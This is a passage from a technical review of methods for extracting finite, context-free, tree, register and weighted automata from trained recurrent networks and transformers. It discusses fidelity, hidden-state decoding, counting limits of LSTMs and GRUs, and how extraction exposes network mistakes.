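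The number of states is also a crude measure of how hard a diagram is to read. In experiments on UML statecharts, a related diagram used in software engineering, the number of states and the number of transitions (arrows) both affected understanding. The minimal DFA for the email language has 13 states and 13 × 38 = 494 arrows, but most of these arrows carry little information. If one arrow can stand for a range such as a–z, and the diagram leaves out the rejecting state that no word can leave, 12 states and 15 arrows remain. A DFA extracted from a network may not simplify as well, because the network may treat each letter slightly differently. The last hypothesis for the email network had 134 states and 134 × 38 = 5,092 arrows.

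A large DFA can also follow a simple rule. The blog post *limits of state diagrams* (2010) shows the state diagram of a queue that holds the numbers 1, 2 and 3. New numbers join at the back, the oldest leaves first, and a full queue ignores new arrivals. The diagram has several hundred states and is unreadable. A few lines of code would explain the queue much better.

Some researchers build readability into the search for an automaton. *Unsupervised Automata Learning via Discrete Optimization* (2023) adds terms that favour arrows into a sink state (a state that no word can leave), arrows that loop back to the same state, and states whose arrows all lead to the same state. Different choices of terms gave four different automata for the same data, and the paper leaves the choice between them to the user because there is "no clear best model". This is a sensible way to choose between minimal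 DFAs that fit a sample equally well, but the choice is based on what the reader finds easy to understand, and the chosen DFA may classify words outside the sample differently from the network.

### The same labels from different mechanisms

Two networks that accept the same words have the same minimal DFA, even if they work differently. A hand-written program that accepts those words has the same minimal DFA too. A DFA with perfect fidelity therefore predicts every label the network gives, but it may not describe what happens inside the network.

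Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, studies six kinds of network, each trained or built by hand to solve simple tasks such as parity. In the recurrent networks, the hidden state moved between regions that matched the states of the automaton. The feed-forward networks counted the 0s and 1s, and their last layer divided the possible counts into accept and reject. The two-state parity DFA describes the labels of both kinds equally well, but it directly describes the steps of only the recurrent ones. Llarena could find the automaton in the feed-forward networks too, but only after breaking their operations into a sequence of smaller steps.

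A DFA describes how a recurrent network works only if there is a map from hidden vectors to DFA states that is consistent with the transitions. For any hidden vector and symbol a, mapping the vector to its DFA state and then following the transition for a must give the same state as letting the network read a and then mapping the new vector. Outputs alone can't show whether such a map exists, so researchers have to look at the hidden vectors.

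### Looking for the states inside the network

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for maps from hidden vectors to DFA states in networks trained on about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. They ran each network and the minimal DFA for its language on the same words, then trained a classifier, called a decoder, to predict the DFA's state from the network's hidden vector. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the DFAs grew.

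Michalenko and colleagues then let the decoder predict groups of states. Starting from the minimal DFA, their program repeatedly merged the two states whose merger made the decoder most accurate. Fewer groups are always easier to predict, so they compared the result with random mergers, which gave lower accuracy. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy. They conclude that the networks represent a coarser version of the minimal DFA. The groups often made sense. For simple email addresses, the program merged two states that both read runs of the letters a to d, in different parts of the address. For dates, it merged states that stand for the same position in the string.

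A network that labels every word correctly can't merge two such states completely, because some suffix separates them. So either the vectors still differ in a way the decoder missed, or the network mislabels some words. Mistakes seem likely, since each network had only 1,000 training words. Michalenko and colleagues found that even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training vectors perfectly, which suggests that some of the states did overlap.

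Better-trained networks separate the states more clearly. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained 1,416 networks on 59 regular languages with up to 12 states, using 50,000 training words for each language. They aimed for perfect accuracy on the validation words in three consecutive epochs, and analysed the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on further words. Logistic regression, a linear method, perfectly separated the sampled hidden state vectors by DFA state in 91% of these networks, and a second linear method did so in 74%.

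The researcher gives these methods the DFA state of each vector, but k-means has to group the vectors without that information. For 58% of the networks, k-means with eight times as many clusters as DFA states never put vectors from different states in the same cluster. It generally needed at least four times as many clusters as states to do well, so a single DFA state usually corresponds to several groups of vectors. When no cluster mixed states, Muškardin and colleagues could extract an automaton that was too large but reduced to the correct minimal DFA.

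A perfect clustering can also be meaningless. Another algorithm, mean shift, found one for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes used as many as 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors. With so many clusters, most vectors share theirs with few or no others, so there is little chance of grouping vectors that should be kept apart.

### How a network gets more states than it needs

The parity network that van Rossem and Saxe studied had the same kind of redundancy. They explain both the mergers during training and the leftover states with a simple model of two nearby hidden vectors. If both should lead to the same outputs and one already leads to them, gradient descent can reduce the error by moving the other vector towards the first. Because the network is a smooth function, its outputs for the two vectors then become more alike.

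In their model, two vectors merge only if the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data, and if roughly

N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C.

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter of the two prefixes, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant that depends on the network's design. At the start of training, reading one symbol multiplies the distance between hidden vectors by G on average, and G is below 1 if the initial weights are small. In the parity data, the shortest continuation is the empty word, so n = 0 and the left side is N/Gᵐ. For the same N, longer prefixes meet the condition more easily. This explains why equivalent states for short prefixes tended to stay separate.

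The condition also implies that mergers need enough training data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary. All the networks fitted their training words, but on words of 100 symbols, those on one side of the boundary did no better than chance, while those on the other labelled every word correctly. A network that fails on long words still has something like a tree inside, with separate states for separate words, whereas one that generalises has a finite automaton. If one network of each kind were trained on the same words, both would label those words identically, so a program given only those labels would return the same DFA for both, even though it would be right for only one of them.

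### States that were there before training

A decoder or clustering program can find states that a network never learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, shows this with small transformers trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from a four-state hidden Markov model. Such a model moves between states at random and emits a random symbol in each. The symbols revealed the current state fairly well in the easy setting but revealed very little about it in the hard setting.

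After training, he divided the transformer's internal vectors into four clusters and estimated how often the transformer moved from one cluster to another. The table shows how far these estimates were from the true transition probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The comparison network had the same design but random weights.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, shuffled clusters |
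|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Only the medium setting shows a clear effect of training. In the easy setting, the trained network does much better than the shuffled clusters, but the untrained network does almost as well. An untrained transformer's vectors already depend on the symbols it has read, and in this setting those symbols are enough to identify the states.

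Abdullah X also tested whether the clusters affect the output. He replaced an internal vector with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. If the clusters behave like states, a replacement from the same cluster should change the prediction less than one from a different cluster. The difference between the two changes was 0.227 in the easy setting, 0.072 in the medium one and only 0.002 in the hard one. He concludes that even the favourable results don't support the claim that the network contains literally discrete states.

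The results don't transfer directly to RNN acceptors, because a prefix determines the state of a DFA but gives only uncertain evidence of the state of a hidden Markov model. Both controls would still be worth using on recurrent networks. Michalenko and colleagues compared their mergers only with random ones. Muškardin and colleagues come closer to a control for training, because they found that clusters mixed fewer DFA states as a network became more accurate. A direct test of the mechanism would replace a hidden vector with another from the same supposed DFA state and check whether every later label stays the same.

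### Are the states only in the eye of the observer?

In the 1990s, Kolen raised a more basic objection in *Fool's Gold*. He argued that a recurrent network is a continuous system and that the discrete states may come from the person who divides it up.

Part of his argument is that a network can drive nearby vectors apart. His example network has three hidden units, reads no input, and outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B. After fifty steps, they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. Using smaller clusters would only delay this spread.

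The other part concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. At a constant speed, each run of r is followed by a run of l whose length differs by at most one. These pairs of runs, collected from wheels of many different speeds, form a language that no DFA can recognise, because the runs can be of any length. The language is context-free, the next class up in the standard hierarchy of formal languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language is not even context-free. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from how the observer measures them.

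This is a good argument against reading too much into a partition of the hidden vectors, but it is much weaker against a DFA for the network's labels. An RNN acceptor labels each word itself, so the observer doesn't choose the labels, and they alone determine the minimal DFA. The wheel example also depends on combining many wheels. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, and a DFA can recognise any finite set of words.

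The evidence mostly suggests that networks trained on regular languages don't scatter nearby vectors as badly as Kolen's example does. Muškardin and colleagues could separate the states in most of their networks, and the clusters didn't become more mixed on words of 100 to 200 symbols as long as the network remained accurate. In the parity network, hidden states merged. But the number of clusters depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings, so part of the objection remains. These results also don't cover networks that have learned non-regular languages. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably hold the states of a DFA as regions of their state space, but can also learn languages that no DFA can process.

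Another response is to make the network discrete. Das and Mozer designed a recurrent network, DOLCE, that groups its hidden vectors during training. It treats each vector as a noisy version of one of a finite set of states and estimates which state is most likely. Because the automaton is then part of the design, it is a much more reliable description of the network. However, this doesn't help with an ordinary network that is already trained.

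Kolen himself accepts extraction as a way of designing an automaton. If the network is used only to find a good DFA, the engineer can throw it away afterwards, and it doesn't matter how it worked.

### Finding mistakes

Extraction can also find a network's mistakes, and for this the DFA doesn't have to be faithful, small or readable. The network that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses labelled all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. They then used it as the teacher for L*, and their program found seven words on which the network disagreed with one of the hypotheses:

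| Word | Search time (seconds) | Network | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| @@y.net | 2.9 | rejects | reject |
| 25.net | 1.6 | accepts | reject |
| 5x.nem | 2.3 | accepts | reject |
| 0ch.nom | 8.0 | rejects | reject |
| 9s.not | 3.3 | rejects | reject |
| 2hs.net | 3.6 | accepts | reject |
| @cp.net | 4.4 | rejects | reject |

For four of the seven counterexamples, only the hypothesis was wrong. The network wrongly accepted the other three, 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, although none has an @ and 5x.nem also lacks a valid ending. The search found all seven words in less than 30 seconds. A search with random words, limited to 400 seconds, found no counterexample beyond the valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start.

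The 134-state automaton was nearly useless as a description of the network, but it suggested where to look for mistakes. The three mistakes found this way are certain, because anyone can run the network on a word such as 25.net and see that it accepts. They don't reveal the network's rule, though. The network accepts 5x.nem but rejects the rather similar 9s.not, and three examples aren't enough to tell why.

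Large test sets can miss such mistakes too. Weiss and colleagues cite a system by Gorman and Sproat that converts between ways of writing numbers. It trained on 22 million examples and made no mistakes on 2.2 million others, but got a few of 240,000 new ones wrong.

Recognising a network's mistake requires knowing the right answer. For email addresses, an exact rule provided it. Without such a rule, a counterexample shows only that the network and the hypothesis classify a word differently, and a person has to decide whether the network's answer is acceptable. That is easy for 25.net but may be much harder for a sequence of medical readings or bank transactions.

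## Networks that count or nest

L*, SAT solvers and state merging all produce DFAs, so they can describe a network exactly only if its language is regular. The language of a network run on a real computer is always regular, and Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) give a short proof in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. If each of D hidden units stores a number in k bits, the network has at most 2^(kD) different hidden vectors, and these can serve as the states of a DFA. Conversely, for any DFA, *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) describes an Elman network with ReLU activations that accepts the same language. This network has one hidden unit for each pair of state and symbol, which makes eight for Tomita's grammar 5.

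For 50 units at 32 bits, the bound is 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ states, too many to help a reader. The size of the bound matters because, although the parity network needed only a few states, some tasks need more and more as the words get longer, and a network can keep distinguishing those states until its precision runs out.

With unlimited precision, the network's language need not be regular. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can then simulate any Turing machine, and the undecidability proof for equivalence queries relies on this theorem. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain why the theorem is a poor guide to trained networks. The simulation reads the whole word first and then computes for as many steps as it needs, whereas an ordinary network takes one step per symbol.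 Pushing a 0 onto one of the simulation's stacks replaces a hidden value g with g/4 + 1/4, and a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 such pushes. Training is also unlikely to find such a delicate construction.

### Counting in an LSTM

What a trained network can do in practice depends on its architecture. An LSTM has a memory vector c in addition to its hidden vector, and updates each entry of c by

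c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and c̃ lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and the previous hidden vector. If it sets both gates to 1, and c̃ to 1 for each a and −1 for each b, then c is the number of a's minus the number of b's. A network can reach and hold these values fairly easily because they are at the ends of their ranges, where the sigmoid and tanh functions level off for large positive or negative inputs.

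A GRU updates its hidden values by

h_t = z_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a number between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. A GRU can count in small steps within the range, but only up to a limit, and it needs precise gate values in the middle of their scale. An Elman network with tanh has the same problem. With ReLU, an Elman network can count by using one unit for increments and another for decrements, but such networks are known to be hard to train.

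Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten hidden units each on two languages that no DFA accepts. A word in aⁿbⁿ is n a's followed by n b's, and a word in aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds n c's at the end.

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU | LSTM test accuracy | GRU test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | works up to n = 256 | accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ from n = 39 | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | works up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² | 98.6% | 86.9% |

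The LSTM's memory values showed clear counters, while the GRU's hidden values were hard to interpret. But the LSTM's counters were slightly inaccurate because its gates never quite reached their limits. If a counter goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b, then after 100 of each it stands at 99 − 98 = 1, as if one b were missing. The trained LSTM made this kind of mistake beyond n = 256, where it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead.

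A DFA that accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 to N needs 2N + 2 states, or 514 for N = 256. It needs N + 1 to record the number of a's so far, N for the number of b's still missing after the first b, and one for words that cannot be extended to an accepted word. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the counter of an LSTM with perfect gates would stick at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, because adding 1 no longer changes the stored number. The language it accepts would therefore be regular, but the minimal DFA would have 33,554,434 states. The rule "count the a's, subtract the b's, and accept at zero if no a follows a b" describes the same network in one line and is wrong only for words with more than 2²⁴ a's.

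### How memory grows with the input

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares architectures by how they behave as all their weights are multiplied by a larger and larger factor. In the limit, every sigmoid and tanh takes one of its extreme values, and the network is saturated. Merrill and Tsilivis suspect that long training pushes networks toward saturation. A saturated network's memory, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations it can reach on words of up to n symbols.

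| Architecture | Reachable configurations | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Elman network with tanh, GRU | constant | constant |
| LSTM, QRNN | polynomial in n | order of log n |
| RNN with a stack | exponential in n | order of n |

A QRNN is a cheaper relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols.

The table can be used to predict which tasks an architecture can handle. Balanced brackets of one type need only a counter for the number of open brackets, so n + 1 configurations are enough for words of n symbols. With two types, such as ( and [, there are 2ⁿ different sequences of n opening brackets, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. A machine with ten states and two counters that range from −n to n has 10 · (2n + 1)² configurations. For n = 20, that is 16,810, but recognising the brackets requires over a million. A saturated LSTM therefore can't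 recognise balanced brackets of two types at every depth, and it can't recognise palindromes for the same reason. A network with a stack has enough memory, and *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) proves that one such design can recognise every context-free language.

Real networks are not fully saturated, so Merrill and colleagues also trained some. One language contained every word that starts with aⁿbⁿ for some n above 0. An LSTM can detect when its counter returns to zero and store that fact. A one-layer QRNN can count, but its gates can't depend on the count. As the theory predicts, the one-layer QRNN did worse than the LSTM and a two-layer QRNN.

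The other language consisted of the words in which the number of a's and the number of b's differ by less than 5. In theory, a one-layer QRNN with a linear classifier can't recognise it, but in the corrected experiments this network had 100% accuracy on words of 64 symbols, the training length, and did worse than the others only on longer words. Merrill and colleagues explain that a finite-state model can do well at the training length because the test words rarely reach counts not covered in training.

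On short words, a small DFA can agree almost perfectly with a network that really counts. For example, one DFA with 33 states tracks the difference from −16 to 16 and ignores any step beyond these limits. It labels more than 99.9% of random 64-symbol words correctly, but it accepts about 27% of random 2,048-symbol words, when only 9% are in the language.

### Small networks and huge automata

Most inputs have limited nesting, and with a limit on depth, balanced brackets form a regular language. For one type of bracket and depth at most m, the minimal DFA has m + 2 states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to m and a dead state for words that cannot be extended to an accepted word. With two types, the DFA needs a state for each possible sequence of open brackets. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ = 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 such sequences, and the dead state brings the total to 2ᵐ⁺¹. No two of these states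 can merge, because a suffix that closes one sequence of open brackets does not correctly close any other.

A network can be much smaller. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) cites a bound from *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) that 3m⌈log k⌉ − m hidden units are enough for k types of bracket, or 2m units for two types.

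| Maximum depth | DFA states, one type | DFA states, two types | Hidden units, two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 512 | 16 |
| 20 | 22 | 2,097,152 | 40 |

The rule is the same in every row. The DFA is large because it has no stack and needs a separate state for every possible stack. So a DFA with two million states does not always mean that the network has learned something complicated.

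Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that transformers of polynomial size can recognise some families of languages that need exponentially larger recurrent networks and doubly exponentially larger DFAs. Their construction uses attention to make a small transformer count up to 2^(2^N), which is over four billion for N = 5. The proof uses a simplified form of attention, and the result also holds at fixed precision. The gap between transformers and recurrent networks extends to state-space models, a newer family of recurrent architectures, because at fixed precision they too have at most 2^(kD) states.

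This doesn't mean that transformers can recognise more languages. In the same setting, they can't recognise the even-length words over the single letter a, although a DFA can with only two states. The result also concerns the worst case, so a transformer trained on a simple language may still be equivalent to a small DFA. But the result rules out a general method for turning transformers into automata of reasonable size. Even deciding whether a transformer accepts any word is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

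### What L* does with nested parentheses

Weiss and colleagues tried their extraction method on a language that no DFA accepts. Its words consist of letters and balanced parentheses, as in a(a)ba. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on about 44,600 words with up to eleven levels of nesting. Both networks labelled all of these words correctly. The program then had 400 seconds to extract a DFA from each network, using the partition of hidden states to search for counterexamples. The table lists the counterexamples it found and the search time for each.

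| Counterexample | GRU (seconds) | LSTM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| )) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| (()) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ((())) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 levels | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 levels | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 levels | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 levels | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 levels | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 9 levels | – | 14.0 |

Almost every hypothesis accepted the balanced words up to some depth, and the next counterexample went one level deeper. With the guided search, the hypotheses reached depth 8 for both networks. With random search, they reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. The last random counterexample, ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew, took 231.5 seconds to find and was full of irrelevant letters. A random six-symbol word over this alphabet is ((())) about once in 482 million tries. Longer words can nest in more ways, but all their parentheses still have to balance. The DFAs from the guided search agreed with both networks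 on 99.98% of the training words, compared with 87% for the GRU and 94% for the LSTM with random search. In a student thesis, Zuurmond also found that L* with random testing learned regular languages accurately from networks but struggled with context-free ones.

After depth 8, the GRU's series broke down. The next counterexample was a deeply nested word with unbalanced parentheses and a v in the middle, which the GRU accepted. One more counterexample followed, and the final DFA only vaguely resembled the earlier ones. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to its most deeply nested training words. This fits the fact that a GRU can't count without limit. The LSTM's series ended because time ran out while L* was processing the nine-level word, so the experiment doesn't show at what depth the LSTM starts to fail.

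A series like this is a good sign that the network has learned something a DFA is ill-suited to describe. For one type of bracket, the ideal hypotheses have 3, 4, 5, … states, and a reader can predict the fifth counterexample from the first four. Scattered errors also make L* propose larger and larger DFAs, but their counterexamples have little in common, as with the email network's 25.net and 5x.nem.

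The pattern also suggests a quick way to check for a counter without running L*. One can run the network on a word with 20 or 100 nested levels, then on the same word with one parenthesis missing. If the network labels both correctly, a counter or stack is probably the better explanation. If it fails beyond some depth, the explanation should include that depth.

### From a series of automata to a grammar

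Yellin and Weiss use the whole series of hypotheses to infer a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb generate every word aⁿbⁿ with n ≥ 1. Starting from S, applying the second rule twice gives aaSbb, and applying the first rule then gives aaabbb.

Suppose that L* proposes DFAs that accept ab, then ab and aabb, then also aaabbb. Each DFA contains the previous one with another copy of ab inserted between an a and a b. The algorithm looks for such insertions:

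1. Walk through two consecutive DFAs in parallel and mark the states of the later one that have no counterpart in the earlier one.
2. Treat the new part as a pattern, a small automaton with one entrance and one exit, and find the state where L* attached it.
3. Record a rule that allows this pattern at this place, such as "ab may go between a and b".
4. Ignore patterns that appear only once in the series, since they are probably noise.
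5. Turn the remaining rules into a grammar.

Yellin and Weiss prove that if a set of such rules generates the series exactly and none of the rules is superfluous, the algorithm finds that set. Real series are less regular, because L* may apply several rules in one step and its first few hypotheses often have the wrong structure. The vote in step 4 made a large difference because wrong patterns rarely occurred twice.

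They tested the method on small LSTMs trained on 15 languages, including variants of aⁿbⁿ and balanced brackets of two, three and four types. The networks predicted the next symbol, so they used a threshold on the probabilities to decide which words the networks accepted. The method produced a correct grammar for ten languages and a nearly correct one for another. For aⁿbⁿ, 16 steps in a series of 18 DFAs added the same pattern.

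Three of the four failures involved alternatives, such as a bracket that can be either ab or cd. L* added one alternative in one hypothesis and the other in the next, and the algorithm could not combine them into a single rule. In the fourth case, the extracted DFAs required a letter d between every pair of brackets, and the resulting grammar did not keep the brackets balanced. Correct grammars can also have unnecessary rules. For two types of bracket, the construction gives twelve rules when four are enough, though a clean-up step can often remove the extra ones.

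These results measure whether the grammar matches the language the network was supposed to learn, rather than its fidelity to the network. Yellin and Weiss acknowledge this. They want a grammar that extends what the network has learned to any depth, and they note that a network with fixed precision can't do this itself. Such a grammar would describe the GRU trained on parentheses well for the first eight levels, but it would miss the unbalanced word that the GRU accepts. It would be more useful for replacing the network than for predicting its mistakes.

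It is also unclear whether networks learn a nesting rule at all. Yellin and Weiss review several studies of networks trained on brackets. In one, by Sennhauser and Berwick, the number of hidden units had to grow exponentially with depth or distance to keep the error rate within 5%, and they concluded that LSTMs learn a statistical approximation instead of the rule. Skachkova, Trost and Klakow found that LSTMs were nearly perfect even on deep and distant brackets, but others object that a simple counter could pass their test. A grammar extracted from the first few levels can't settle this, because a network that has learned the rule and one that approximates it could give the same labels at those levels.

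The method also can't find every grammar. For instance, its rules can't express palindromes with a marker in the middle. And no context-free grammar generates aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which an LSTM can learn with two counters.

### Reading words as trees

Another approach puts the nesting into the input, so that the automaton doesn't have to remember it. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) applies this to visibly pushdown languages, in which each symbol always opens a level, always closes one, or always does neither. Balanced brackets are the standard example. Palindromes don't qualify, because the same symbol would have to open a level in the first half and close one in the second (Bollig and Khmelnitsky, 2021).

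Da Silva and Yovine explain the encoding. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two children. The left child is the tree for whatever stands inside the brackets. The right child is the matching closing bracket, with the tree for the rest of the word below it. Empty words become leaves. A tree automaton then works upwards from the leaves and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and its children's states. For one type of bracket, two states are enough:

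- A leaf gets the state "balanced".
- A closing bracket above a "balanced" node gets the state "closed".
- An opening bracket with a "balanced" left child and a "closed" right child gets the state "balanced".

The automaton accepts a tree if its root is "balanced". These three rules work at any depth. For two types, three states and five rules are enough, whereas a DFA needs 512 states just to handle depths up to 8.

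A version of L* for trees learns these automata. The original method looks for counterexamples by combining random words with an exploration of the network's hidden states using A* search, a standard technique for finding short paths. The paper reports "good preliminary results" on networks from earlier studies. Da Silva and Yovine replaced this search with random trees, so their version needs only the network's labels. When the learner received exact answers instead of a network's, the automata it learned for the paper's 15 target languages had one to four states.

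Da Silva and Yovine point out a serious flaw in the original method. If a tree doesn't correspond to a word with properly matched brackets, the program rejects it without running the network, so it could never have found the unbalanced word that the GRU accepted. Their own version runs the network on such words and records any that it accepts. A single one proves that the network's language is not visibly pushdown for the chosen roles of the symbols. On the 15 exact targets, 24,228 such checks found no accepted words, as expected. For a transformer trained on one type of bracket, however, the tree automaton grew to 53 states, compared with two when the program ignored unbalanced words. The extracted grammar was the same in both cases, so a user who looks only at the grammar would still miss the network's mistakes.

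### Registers for numbers

When the inputs are numbers, the alphabet may be infinite, and the rule may depend on comparisons between values. Dividing the numbers into ranges, as in the method for lattice automata, handles such comparisons badly. To check that a sequence is strictly increasing, a DFA with 1,000 ranges needs 1,002 states, and it still can't compare two numbers in the same range. A register automaton can do the check with two states and one register, by storing the last number and comparing it with the next.

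Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use register automata as surrogates for LSTMs and transformers. Their program needs only the network's labels. It makes random changes to the arrows and accepting states of a small register automaton, mostly keeping those that fit the labelled sequences better but occasionally accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It then compares the automaton with the network on 600 new sequences. If they disagree on at most 30, they agree on at least 90% of sequences from the same distribution, with 95% confidence. The program also looks for small changes to the input that flip the surrogate's label and checks whether they flip the network's label too.

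The test languages included versions of the Tomita grammars and eleven trend patterns from stock trading, such as prices whose peaks and troughs both keep rising. For all but one of these 18 languages, the search found automata that were at least 99.4% accurate, with two to six states and one or two registers. The exception was the version of Tomita's grammar 5, for which the search reached only 79% accuracy after more than twelve minutes. L* needs only 27 membership queries to learn the original grammar 5, so this failure comes from the search method and is not evidence that the language is hard to describe. RALib, an active learner for register automata, learned all seven Tomita versions exactly within 30 seconds, though it queried the languages themselves and failed on the three trend patterns that need two registers.

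Hong and colleagues then ran the full procedure 190 times, with different networks and definitions of a small change. It accepted a surrogate in only 38 runs, and these surrogates agreed with the network on at least 95.2% of the validation sequences. In 142 runs, it found a small change that flipped the network's own label, and the other ten runs were inconclusive. So the search for a surrogate often exposed a weakness in the network first, much as L* did with the email addresses.

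The computation needed to check for small changes grows exponentially with the number of registers, and some networks may have no small register automaton. Registers also don't help with counting. If the input contains only two different numbers, a register can hold only finitely many values, so the register automaton is a compact way of writing a DFA and, like any DFA, can't recognise aⁿbⁿ.

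## Automata for networks that output probabilities

Yellin and Weiss needed a threshold to label words as positive or negative because their networks were language models, which give a probability to every possible next symbol and to an end marker. The probability of a word is the product of these probabilities along the word. The threshold sets which probabilities are high enough for a positive label.

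### Accepting words above a threshold

A simple rule is to accept a word if each of its symbols, and the end marker, has probability at least t at the point where it occurs. Take a model with two states over {a, b}:

| State | Next symbol a | Next symbol b | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (initial) | 0.5, stays in P | 0.3, goes to Q | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.1, goes to P | 0.6, stays in Q | 0.3 |

The language depends on t:

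| Threshold t | Accepted words | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | all words | 1 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.2 | any number of a's, then any number of b's | 3 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | any number of a's, then at least one b | 3 |
| above 0.3 | none | 1 |

These DFAs are exact for their thresholds, but none of them gives the probability of a word. For example, at t = 0.2, the DFA rejects ba, which has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, but accepts ten a's followed by a b, which is nearly 70 times less likely.

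A network trained on this model would learn the probabilities only approximately, so it might end a word with probability 0.199 after some runs of a's and 0.201 after others. At t = 0.2 these differences would look like scattered errors and could make the minimal DFA huge, but at t = 0.15 they would have no effect. It is therefore safer to put t in a gap between the probabilities that the network actually gives, and to try several values.

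*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) instead applies the threshold to the probability that a machine accepts the whole word. This works badly for language models, because their word probabilities add up to at most 1. At most 1/t words can then have probability t or more, so a threshold of t always gives a finite language.

### Two kinds of automata with probabilities

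The two-state model above is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a DFA in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol and the end marker instead of an accept or reject label. Two prefixes can share a state if the model gives the same distribution after both, and still does when any continuation is added to both. This is the Myhill-Nerode condition with distributions in place of labels.

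A weighted automaton is more general. It has a row vector α of initial weights, a column vector β of final weights and a matrix A for each symbol. The weight of a word x₁x₂…xₙ is

f(x₁x₂…xₙ) = α · A(x₁) · A(x₂) · … · A(xₙ) · β.

Multiplying the matrices adds up the weights of all paths that the word can take, whereas a PDFA follows only one path for each word. In an example from Eyraud and colleagues, the word ab has two paths through a two-state automaton, with weights 1/24 and 1/96, so its total weight is 5/96.

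This makes weighted automata more powerful than PDFAs. Suppose that a model writes a string of a's, and that one hidden toss of a fair coin at the start sets its probability of stopping at each step to 1/2 for heads or 1/4 for tails. Given only the a's written so far, the probability of stopping is 0.375 at the start, 0.35 after one a and 0.327 after two. It keeps falling towards 0.25 and never repeats, so a PDFA would need infinitely many states. A weighted automaton needs two, one for each side of the coin.

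### L* with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to extract PDFAs from language models. As in L*, the observation table has a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, but each cell holds the probability of the suffix's last symbol given the prefix and the rest of the suffix. The first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so each row starts with a full next-symbol distribution.

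Whole-word probabilities would not work here because they shrink with length. In the two-state model, the word made of twenty a's followed by a b has a probability of about 9 in 100 million. With any reasonable tolerance, the probabilities of all long words would be indistinguishable from zero.

A tolerance is necessary because a network's probabilities are almost never exactly equal after two different prefixes. The algorithm treats two rows as equal if no cell differs by more than the tolerance, for which 0.1 was the usual value. Then it proceeds much like L*:

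1. Extend the table until it is closed and consistent, with "equal" meaning equal within the tolerance.
2. Group the prefixes into states. All rows in a group must be equal within the tolerance, and each symbol must lead from a group to only one group.
3. Average the probabilities in each group, giving more weight to likelier prefixes.
4. Sample words and look for a prefix after which the network and the PDFA differ by more than the tolerance. If there is one, add it and its own prefixes to the table.

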